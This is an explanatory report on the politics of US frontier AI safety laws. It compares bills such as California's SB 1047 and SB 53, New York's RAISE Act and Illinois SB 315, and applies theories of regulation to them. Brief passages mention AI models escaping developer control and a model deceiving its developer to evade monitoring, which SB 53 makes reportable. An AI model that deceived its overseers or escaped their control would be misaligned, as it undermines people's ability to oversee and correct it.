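# The politics of frontier AI safety laws and the turn to transparency rules

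## Frontier AI bills and the people who contest them

Frontier AI safety laws aim to prevent large-scale harm by placing duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The first such bill in the United States was California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted narrower laws. A bill in Utah failed, and members of Congress have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would move much of this regulation to the federal level.

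These bills are a small part of American AI legislation. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Many AI bills cover particular uses, such as deepfakes or chatbots for children, while frontier bills cover the developer and the model itself.

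### Which models, which harms

Most of these bills define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with a total of more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold comes from President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 and remains the reference point for most state bills, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Computing power is a convenient proxy for what a model can do because the developer knows the figure before anyone has tested the model, but it is also crude. Newsom objected in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Critics of SB 1047 also feared that a fixed number would eventually cover routine development, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) in *The State of State AI Law*.

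Outside analysts disagree on how many models exceed the compute threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* counted none. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three as of May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5), with about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Developers rarely publish their training figures, so even three is probably an undercount. Most bills also set a financial threshold to exempt small firms. California's SB 53, for instance, applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

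These bills target catastrophic risk, which in recent state laws usually means an event that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the ways a model might contribute to such an event: help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight; or escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover discrimination, loss of privacy or loss of work. European rules also cover violations of fundamental rights.

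### Five kinds of duty

The bills differ most in what they demand of a developer. Five kinds of duty recur, and they run roughly from light to heavy.

The lightest requirement is to publish and report, and a law that goes no further is a transparency rule. The developer writes a safety framework, a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, posts it publicly, and reports serious incidents to the authorities. Under SB 53, a developer must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Brookings, and it applies to a breach of the disclosure law whether or not anyone is harmed. A transparency rule does not set how safe a model must be, so a developer can comply by publishing a modest plan and following it.

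In a third-party audit, an outside body checks the developer's conduct. How much this adds depends on the standard the auditor uses. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own framework. The largest would also have to hire a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework was good enough.

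Under a standard of conduct, the legislature itself sets a limit that the developer may not cross. The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model in the state if doing so created an "unreasonable" risk of an incident causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final text dropped the ban.

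SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down fully, which the press often calls a kill switch. The provision alarmed supporters of open models, whose weights (the numerical parameters that make a model work) anyone can download, because a developer cannot easily switch off copies on other people's machines. A duty to build in a shutdown mechanism differs from a government power to order a shutdown, though a bill may contain both. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

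The heaviest duty is to pay for harm. SB 1047 would have created new statutory liability for developers whose models caused or materially enabled "critical harms". A company can budget for a penalty for late paperwork because the penalty is capped, but a court would set damages for a catastrophe after the event, and they could run to billions.

The ranking is approximate, because a demanding audit every six months could cost a company more than a shutdown mechanism it never has to use.

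### Who wants what

AI safety advocates press for rules against catastrophic harm from advanced AI. They include researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, who supported SB 1047 and has argued that companies should not assess their own safety. Advocates want binding duties and outside checks, but they are wary of a federal law because it could displace existing state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but still judged it worse than nothing as written because it would displace state laws.

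Frontier developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, take different positions on regulation. OpenAI publicly called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023. Anthropic published a model transparency framework meant for legislators and later endorsed the final version of SB 53. Brookings reports that OpenAI and Google did not oppose that law but stressed the need for federal rules to prevent fifty different state regimes. Accepting SB 53 demanded fairly little of the large companies, since much of it requires what they already claimed to do.

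Investors and trade associations worry that the laws will affect more than the handful of firms they cover. Some venture capitalists expect disclosure to become a condition of contracts and funding, which would raise costs for start-ups that no statute covers. CCIA, a trade association, wants one national rulebook. Its president, Matt Schruers, said at a panel in December 2026 that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the real question was whether companies would have a harmonised national approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association estimates the federal saving from such a rulebook at about $600 billion through 2035, based on its own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

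Privacy, labour and consumer groups often side with safety advocates on the displacement of state law, although they are concerned about different harms. Many of the state laws they care about concern children, civil rights or fraud, and a broad federal statute could override those along with the frontier laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, made that complaint about the June draft in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), which also reported that labour groups opposed the draft. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, wants Congress to identify the strongest state protections and match them.

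The state legislators who write frontier AI bills come from both parties. Wiener in California and the RAISE Act's sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, are Democrats, while Sarah Lightner in Michigan and Doug Fiefia in Utah are Republicans. Even when they disagree about what a bill should require, legislators tend to defend their right to legislate. In June 2026, 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year federal freeze on state AI laws. Governors, who sign or veto the bills, answer for their state's economy as well as its safety. Newsom, whose state is home to most of the large developers, vetoed SB 1047, commissioned an expert report on frontier policy, and signed SB 53 a year later.

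Congress has so far passed no frontier AI law, but it has also declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and enough governorships to hold 30.

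President Donald Trump's White House wants a light national standard and has opposed state laws through executive action, which requires no new statute. Its position has shifted somewhat since April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities. The administration considered requiring government review of such models but settled in June for a voluntary scheme.

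### How a bill becomes law, and what federal law can undo

A state bill goes first to one or more committees, whose members can amend it, hold it back or send it on. It then needs a majority in both chambers of the legislature before it reaches the governor, who may sign or veto it. Most state constitutions let legislators override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. They seldom manage this, so supporters of a vetoed bill usually have to introduce a new one. New York's governor can also negotiate changes with a bill's sponsors after the legislature has voted, and sign the bill on the understanding that legislators will pass those changes later. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2025 to do this with the RAISE Act, and signed it that December.

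Federal law can still override a state law through preemption. Congress can do this by statute, but a president cannot repeal a state law by order, as EPIC's director, Alan Butler, has argued throughout the dispute. Trump's December 2025 order instead set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

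When Congress preempts state law, it can set a floor or a ceiling. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report most serious incidents. A stricter state law requiring reports within 48 hours would stand if the federal rule were a floor, but if it were a ceiling, developers would have 72 hours everywhere. The act's sponsors introduced it with a ceiling on disclosure, audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 one of them, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed turning the ceiling into a floor.

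### Six bills and a question

The table sets out the bills that matter most, in order of date. "Strongest duty" refers to the five kinds described above.

| Bill | Date | Strongest duty | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Introduced February 2024 | Pay for harm; also a shutdown duty | Vetoed September 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act | Passed June 2025 | Standard of conduct as passed; publish and report as signed | Signed December 2025, with amendments |
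| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Publish and report | Law |
| Utah HB 286 | 2026 session | Publish and report | Died in the state Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed May 2026 | Third-party audit | Law |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Third-party audit; also a government power to suspend a model | Pending; Trahan is reworking it |

Whether a frontier AI bill passes, and in what form, seems to depend on how demanding its requirements are. CSIS concludes that the most demanding proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice became law, and the contrast between SB 1047 and SB 53 fits that conclusion well.

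Utah's HB 286 covered the same class of models as SB 53. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within fifteen days, much as SB 53 does, and added a child-protection plan for popular chatbots. The bill failed after the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Illinois, by contrast, enacted a law that requires third-party audits, which the final texts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave optional, according to CSIS. Legislators in California and New York had both tried to make audits mandatory but gave up. A bill's fate evidently depends on its opponents and timing as well as its content.

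Six bills are too few to separate these causes by comparison alone, because they differ in state, year, sponsor and governing party. Other evidence helps but is incomplete. Successive drafts show which duty was removed, but not who asked for its removal or whether the sponsor had included it to trade away. Votes are public, but much of the deciding happens outside them. HB 286, for example, cleared a House committee without dissent, and its sponsor, Fiefia, later withdrew it. Spending records show how much companies and super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them) spent, but not whether the money changed a vote or supported people who already agreed.

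Opinion polls are better at measuring which side people favour than at measuring salience, or how much an issue affects their vote. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The result combines both subjects, so some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. We can be more confident in an explanation when it is supported by sources that miss different things, for example when a duty is removed from a bill soon after companies lobby against it and the governor gives their objection as the reason.

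## What political theory predicts about regulation and disclosure

Theories of regulation offer explanations for why legislatures place duties on some industries and not others, and why they often choose a light duty when heavier ones are available. The main theories predate frontier AI by decades, so applying them to it requires judgement about who gains from a bill, who bears the burden and who can block it.

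### Who pays and who benefits

In the 1970s the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. Either can fall on a few identifiable groups or spread thinly across the population. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) lists Wilson's names for the four resulting kinds of politics.

| Costs | Benefits | Wilson's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
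| Concentrated | Diffuse | Entrepreneurial politics | Car safety rules |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Client politics | A subsidy for one product |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest group politics | Unions and employers contesting labour law |
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | Social security |

A frontier safety bill looks most like entrepreneurial politics. A handful of developers would pay for the audits or the damages, while everyone would get a small, uncertain benefit from a lower chance of catastrophe. Each developer therefore has much more reason to lobby than the average voter does. Environmental law has the same structure. Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, describes people who want clean air as a classic case of a large, disorganised group, whereas the costs of clean-air rules fall mainly on relatively few companies.

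Such laws do pass, though. Wilson pointed to the American car safety legislation of the 1960s, which Congress enacted over the objections of well-organised businesses. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson 1980) sets out Wilson's explanation. Legislators can gain a lot of publicity by attacking an "evil", preferably one they can blame on a particular company, and a dramatic event helps them find an audience. Sponsors then have little incentive to bargain, because compromise "would be to sacrifice the capacity of the bill to mobilize support". On this view, strict bills should pass or fail more or less whole. The RAISE Act does not fit this prediction well, because its sponsors agreed to cut it back to a transparency rule.

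Another problem with sorting bills this way, raised by the legal scholar Peter Schuck, is that often nobody knows who will bear the costs or get the benefits. That is certainly true of AI. If legislators believe the investors who say that start-ups will pay, the costs no longer look concentrated and the dispute becomes a general one about whether the country should regulate AI, so both sides have a reason to argue about who pays.

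Gustavsson raised a different objection, that a policy's classification depends on the baseline. Compared with having no income tax, a high top rate in Sweden takes from a few people to benefit many. But when parliament debates cutting that rate from 65 to 60 per cent, the people involved see a benefit for a few at the expense of the majority. A federal ceiling on AI rules is ambiguous in the same way. It imposes duties on developers compared with no law at all, but relieves them of duties if stricter state laws are already in force, which makes it closer to client politics. A company could therefore consistently oppose a federal bill in 2023 and support the same text three years later if states had passed stricter laws in between.

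### What large developers might want from a law

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit. He thought industries sought several favours from the state, including subsidies and price controls, but the most relevant here is control over new entrants. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938.

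Stigler tested his approach on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened railroads mainly on short journeys, so he expected looser limits in states where the average rail journey was long. He also expected looser limits where more farmers owned trucks and where the roads were better. All three predictions held for four-wheel trucks. Together, the three factors accounted for about half of the variation in those limits among the 48 states, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits the idea that economic interests shape rules, although a correlation cannot show how the railroads influenced the limits.

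Applied to AI, the theory suggests that large developers will favour rules that they can meet cheaply but their rivals cannot. A licence, like the one OpenAI called for in 2023, is the obvious example, and a transparency rule that matches large developers' existing practice is a milder one. But the exemptions in most frontier bills protect small firms, which a barrier to entry would hurt. Stigler had a partial answer, which is that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. For example, when the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas worth 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest got 3.8 per cent. Stigler may well be right, but the theory is hard to test if it can explain both a barrier to newcomers and an exemption for them.

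Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on Stigler to argue that AI-specific laws will entrench the largest technology companies. He would rely instead on general law, including the right to sue for harm. Someone persuaded by Stigler therefore need not side with the industry on everything, and might reject a transparency statute but still want developers to face negligence claims.

Wilson himself found this kind of explanation too simple, and thought a single theory of regulatory politics would be about as useful as a single theory of disease. DeLong adds that the idea of industry capture influenced regulatory politics in the 1960s and 1970s. Legislators who know this idea may distrust an AI bill because a large developer has endorsed it.

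### When few voters are watching

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan, which matter a great deal to managers but very little to most voters. Culpepper (2010) wrote in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". On an obscure issue, companies have more capacity to lobby, and legislators defer to them because companies seem to know the subject. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper 2011) rates these advantages above campaign donations as sources of influence. Deferring to companies becomes risky for politicians once voters care about the issue.

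Frontier AI is well suited to quiet politics because few people outside the industry can judge whether 10^26 operations is a sensible threshold or whether a developer's plan for testing biological risks is adequate. While public attention is low, we should expect rules that developers find acceptable, and a transparency rule based on their own documents is a likely candidate. Stricter duties would have a better chance if AI became an issue on which voters chose their governor.

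According to American Affairs, Mark A. Smith examined well over two thousand issues on which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, took a position. He found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Part of the reason is that businesses tend to unite on issues that the public also notices.

Divisions among AI companies could matter as much as salience. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) describes how large British banks stopped defending their common interests after the financial crisis, once the government had made clear that harsh changes were coming. Each bank instead fought for terms that suited its own structure. A legislature might divide AI developers in a similar way, for example by writing a law around the practices of the developer most willing to accept it.

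It is less clear that public anger would produce a law. Niskanen Center's *Can Corporate Scandals Reinvigorate Democracy* discusses a book by Culpepper and Taeku Lee, who find that corporate scandals can mobilise the public against big business, although the record of policy change afterwards is mixed, especially in the United States. Partisanship is one likely reason. Prospect reports that in a survey taken soon after the scandal at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, 31 per cent of Democrats but only 14 per cent of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation. An AI disaster that split voters in this way would draw public attention to the issue without creating a majority for any particular policy.

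### Openings and vetoes

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is mostly about timing. Kingdon interviewed people in and around the federal government and concluded that the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists work on, and the political mood develop largely separately. A policy window opens when a problem suddenly seems urgent or an election changes who is in charge. Someone with a proposal ready can then present it as a solution to the problem and get it passed before attention moves on.

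On this account, the bill that passes after an AI incident will be one that somebody had already drafted. Sponsors should therefore keep failed bills up to date, since a bill that dies in one session may be what a governor wants in the next. The weakness of the idea is that almost any successful bill can seem, in hindsight, to have had a policy window. The idea also fits sudden events better than slow ones. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* studies three "fast-burning" crises and three "creeping" ones, and notes that researchers know less about how people push for change in crises than in normal times. A cyberattack by an AI agent would be fast-burning, while a steady rise in what models can do is a creeping problem that gives legislators no particular date by which to act.

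George Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy changes only if every veto player, meaning a person or body whose agreement is required, prefers the new policy to the existing one. Change becomes harder when there are more veto players or their preferences diverge. Most bills in Congress need 60 Senate votes to end debate, a hurdle that most states lack. So we should expect states to act before Congress, and the final text to be close to what the most reluctant veto player will accept. However, the theory mainly covers formal powers, so it may not account for outside pressure. Utah's HB 286 failed after a letter from the White House, which had no vote in the state's legislature.

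The law already in force also affects what a veto player will accept. For example, a governor who wants a light rule for AI developers might sign a bill somewhat stricter than she would like if the alternative is no law at all. Once a light law is in force, she has what she wants and no reason to sign a stricter one. Passing a light law early could therefore make a stricter one harder to pass until someone else is governor.

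Wilson's work suggests the opposite. According to Gustavsson, Wilson distinguished sharply between adopting a new policy and amending an old one. The debate over a new policy is partly about whether government should be involved at all, but once the law passes, people soon take the new power for granted and that part of the debate fades. A legislature that already requires safety frameworks might therefore find it fairly easy to require audits of them.

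### Disclosure as a first step or as a substitute

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined 18 transparency policies to find out when publishing information changes what companies do. Hygiene grades in restaurant windows, for example, can lead owners to clean their kitchens if diners see the grades, understand them and avoid restaurants with bad ones, and if owners notice the lost business. If any of these steps fails, the policy achieves little. Steps often fail because the information is poor or because companies find loopholes.

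In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that most people neither read nor understand the information that companies must give them. Legislators keep requiring it anyway, they say, because a disclosure law looks like action, costs the government little and provokes little opposition. If they are right, the passage of a transparency rule is almost no evidence that it will work.

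Their argument is mostly about consumers, and few consumers will ever read a safety framework. The likely readers are regulators, researchers, journalists and perhaps insurers, who can understand one but lack the diner's ability to go elsewhere. A researcher who spots a weak plan can embarrass the company, but the company doesn't have to change the plan unless someone has the power to force it to.

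*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this literature to rules such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data. It identifies three gaps: the required information may not serve the law's stated purpose, nobody may check that it is accurate, and even accurate information may not change how developers behave. Checking is particularly hard because outsiders can seldom confirm a data summary by examining the finished model. Safety frameworks have much the same problem, since someone testing a model from outside cannot tell whether the developer ran the pre-release tests it promised.

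The value of a transparency rule therefore depends partly on what follows it. The rule can be a first step if legislators and regulators use the published material to write stronger duties, such as audits, which need a written plan to check against, or it can replace those duties if its passage lets everyone treat the problem as dealt with. Shen and colleagues cite the term "transparency-washing" for disclosure that creates an illusion of substantive change and so serves the companies' interests. The law's wording may be identical in both cases, so the difference becomes clear only later.

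### An invented example: the sponsor's choice

Suppose a state senator has time to push one AI bill this year. She scores each possible bill by how much she thinks it would reduce risk, then multiplies that score by its chance of passing. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Bill | Value if passed | Chance before an incident | Expected value | Chance after an incident | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
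| Disclosure | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Audits | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Liability | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

In a year without a public incident, she should choose disclosure, even though she thinks liability would do more than three times as much good. After an incident, of which there were several in 2026, audits become the best choice. Disclosure was already likely to pass, so the incident adds little to its chances, while the audit bill's chance rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The liability bill's chance doubles, but liability still ranks last and would need a chance above 0.35 to beat audits.

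The model's most serious omission is how passing one bill affects the chances of passing later ones. Before the incident, disclosure leads audits by only 0.4. Suppose a disclosure law would use up the political will to pass a stronger law, and the senator values that loss at more than 0.5. The disclosure bill has a 0.8 chance of passing, so the expected loss is more than 0.4, and audits become the better choice even before the incident, as long as an audit law would not do the same damage. If disclosure would instead make a later audit law easier to pass, its lead grows.

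A failed bill can have some value too. SB 1047, for example, prompted Newsom's expert report. The model also assumes that each bill's content and chance of becoming law are set in advance. In practice, a sponsor can drop a duty to win over a governor, and opponents spend more against the bills they fear most.

### Predictions to test

Political theory can identify possible causes of the outcome, but it can't establish which ones mattered. It is still useful for deciding where to look, and the theories disagree often enough that what happened can be evidence against some of them.

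1. **Timing.** Wilson and Kingdon would both expect duties heavier than disclosure to pass soon after a public incident or a change of government. Several strict laws passed in quiet years would be evidence against them.

2. **Salience.** If Culpepper is right, final texts should move away from what developers asked for as voters pay more attention to AI. Stigler gives us more reason to expect the developers' preferred terms to survive. Comparing company letters with final texts, in quiet years and loud ones, would help to separate the two.

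3. **Compromise.** Tsebelis leads us to expect sponsors to drop the duties that the most reluctant veto player objects to. Wilson expects sponsors of this kind of bill to resist compromise, because a softer bill attracts less public support.

4. **Small firms.** On Stigler's account, large developers should support rules that weigh more heavily on newcomers and oppose exemptions for small firms. If they accept the exemptions without a fight, his theory explains less here than it does for airlines.

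5. **What follows disclosure.** If people come to take a transparency rule for granted, as Wilson suggests, states that have one should adopt audits sooner than similar states that do not. If the rule works as a substitute, or simply gives a reluctant governor all she wanted, those states should stall, at least until an incident or an election changes the position.

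## The bill texts compared: which duties survived

Successive drafts of a bill show what its sponsor gave up in bargaining with a reluctant governor or a worried company. CSIS compared nine documents on frontier AI, including several drafts of some, up to June 2026. Six are state bills: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and two that had not passed by then, Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630. The other three are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that 20 leading companies signed around the Seoul summit of May 2024, a transparency framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators, and the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models. The Code is voluntary, and its signatories commit to detailed measures for complying with the EU's AI Act.

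### What the nine documents share

All nine texts require a developer to write a safety framework, assess the risks of its models, take measures to reduce those risks, and publish the framework, at least in redacted or summary form. All except Anthropic's proposal also require developers to protect their models from theft or tampering. Most of the bills add record-keeping, regular reviews of the framework, and risk thresholds that the developer sets in advance.

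Some of this agreement comes from the choice of documents. CSIS selected texts on the same subject from a period of about two years. It included Anthropic's proposal rather than Google's or OpenAI's framework because Anthropic meant the proposal to inform the state bills. The clauses that disappeared from the drafts are more revealing than this agreement.

CSIS's main finding is that the heaviest proposals failed while those close to company practice became law. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) supports the second point. In it, California legislators declared that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. There is less evidence that the heaviest proposals failed. Of the six state bills, only SB 1047 had failed outright. RAISE became law after its sponsors cut its heavier duties,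 and Michigan and Massachusetts had yet to decide. The pattern therefore applies mostly to clauses rather than whole bills, though Illinois enacted one of the heavier clauses.

### Duties by bill

The SB 53 column below follows the statute, and the Illinois column follows SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The other columns draw mainly on CSIS and on *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy. A blank cell means that neither of these two sources gives the provision. "Optional" means that a developer doesn't have to use outside assessors but must disclose whether it did.

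| Duty | SB 1047 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended | SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | Michigan H.B. 4668 | Massachusetts S. 2630 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Yes | Yes |
| Publication | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Third-party audit | Annual | | Optional | Optional | Annual, from 2028 | Required | Optional |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 if life is at risk | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 if life is at risk | Developer decides | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk |
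| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shutdown duty | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | |
| Ban on risky deployment | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | | |
| New liability for harm | Yes | | | No | No | | |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | | |

The Future of Privacy Forum misleadingly lists RAISE's original deployment ban under "strict liability". Strict liability usually means paying for harm regardless of fault, but the ban applied only to models that posed an "unreasonable" risk, so a court would have had to judge whether the developer's decision was reasonable.

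The bills also differ in which developers and harms they cover.

| Threshold | SB 1047 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended | SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | Michigan H.B. 4668 | Massachusetts S. 2630 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10^26 operations and $100 million; lower for fine-tuned models | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | $5 million for the model and $100 million across models in a year | 10^26 operations |
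| Annual revenue | None | None | $500 million | $500 million for the main duties | $500 million for the main duties | None | $500 million |
| Harm | Mass casualties or $500 million | 100 casualties or $1 billion | 50 casualties or $1 billion | 50 casualties or $1 billion | 50 casualties or $1 billion | 100 casualties or $1 billion | 50 casualties or $1 billion |

SB 1047 also covered more of the supply chain. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were, and placed duties on auditors. An earlier version of RAISE covered distilled models, which developers train cheaply on the outputs of larger ones. CSIS thinks that clause was a response to DeepSeek-R1, a low-cost Chinese model released in January 2025. New York's legislators later dropped the clause, perhaps because a small model can be dangerous without being distilled.

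### What the two statutes require

SB 53 requires large developers to cover ten subjects in their frameworks, including how they identify dangerous capabilities, secure unreleased weights, and manage risks from models they use internally. Developers choose the content but must comply with what they have written, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if they don't. The law therefore makes voluntary promises enforceable, but a company can materially change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

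SB 53 requires developers to report theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if it leads to death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to evade monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

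CSIS's account of the two statutes needs correcting in four places.

- **Illinois's deadline.** CSIS gives 15 days for most incidents. The act allows 72 hours from the point at which the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred.
- **SB 53's start.** CSIS has the law applying from January 2027, but the 2027 dates in the statute concern reports that state agencies must write. Most California laws take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, as GovBuddy's *SB 53* notes, which puts the start at January 1, 2026.
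- **Smaller developers.** CSIS treats SB 53 as covering only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. In fact, any developer of a frontier model must publish a basic report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. The penalty clause covers only large developers, however, so a smaller one that concealed an incident would break the law without facing the $1 million penalty.
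- **Auditors in Illinois.** CSIS warns that auditors could face penalties. The act's penalties apply to developers.

The correct figures make Illinois look stricter than CSIS suggests, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, overstates how much the law adds to SB 53. Alongside the audit, it lists stronger internal reporting channels for whistleblowers and state control over local AI rules as distinctive features. SB 53 already requires an anonymous channel with monthly updates to the employee and overrides local rules on frontier developers' handling of catastrophic risk. Illinois's other additions are the shorter deadline, the higher penalty for repeat violations, and an annual disclosure statement naming a developer's main owners. Large developers must also pay fees that cover the cost of running the scheme.

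In Illinois, large developers must file the disclosure statement from January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement and the duty to write and follow a safety framework start a year later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the delay as time for developers to fit the new requirements into their programmes for California and New York.

### Stricter and looser at once

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk became broader in one respect and narrower in another as the bill moved through the legislature. The July 2025 draft set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), and the final law lowered the number to 50. But the draft also covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the final law requires a single incident. A series of smaller attacks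 that together killed 60 people would have fallen short of the draft's threshold, and would fall outside the final law because the deaths didn't come from a single incident.

The July draft would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer starting in 2027. In the final version, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that its threshold could miss small but dangerous models. The final version makes a gap like that slower to correct.

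The largest losses occurred between SB 1047 and SB 53. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* scored SB 53 on ten principles of AI governance and gave it nothing above "partial". It found that SB 1047 would have done better on safety, accountability and governance because it had bans on deployment, compulsory audits and a dedicated regulatory board. The analysis uses its own list of principles, and some of SB 53's low marks are for matters the law was not meant to regulate, such as data quality. The missing audits and deployment limits are harder to excuse because they bear directly on catastrophic risk.

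### The audit clause through the drafts

SB 1047 would have required annual audits by outside assessors. Wiener's first version of SB 53, in February 2025, was mainly a whistleblower bill. MultiState reports that some supporters of safety legislation were disappointed that it had no reporting or audit duties. In July, Wiener rewrote the bill around published safety plans. According to CSIS, a duty to retain an outside evaluator was added that month but removed before the bill reached Newsom. The final law only requires developers to describe how they use third parties and how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model.

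RAISE also began with an audit duty. CSIS reports that the clause met fierce opposition, and the signed text left audits optional.

Illinois legislators had at least two other frontier AI bills to draw on for SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), which State Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced in February, combined a safety framework with incident reporting and penalties. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, from Representative Daniel Didech, included third-party audits of large developers. SB 315 has the same title as Edly-Allen's bill and, like Didech's, includes an audit duty. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) records that SB 315 began in January 2025 as an unrelated bill, and that the Senate later replaced its entire text. LegiScan's log of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), shows that Edly-Allen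 filed the replacement on May 11, 2026 and the Senate passed it ten days later. Didech became its House sponsor, and the House approved it on May 27 without amendment. Opponents therefore had much less time to attack the audit clause than they had in California, although speed alone does not explain why the clause survived.

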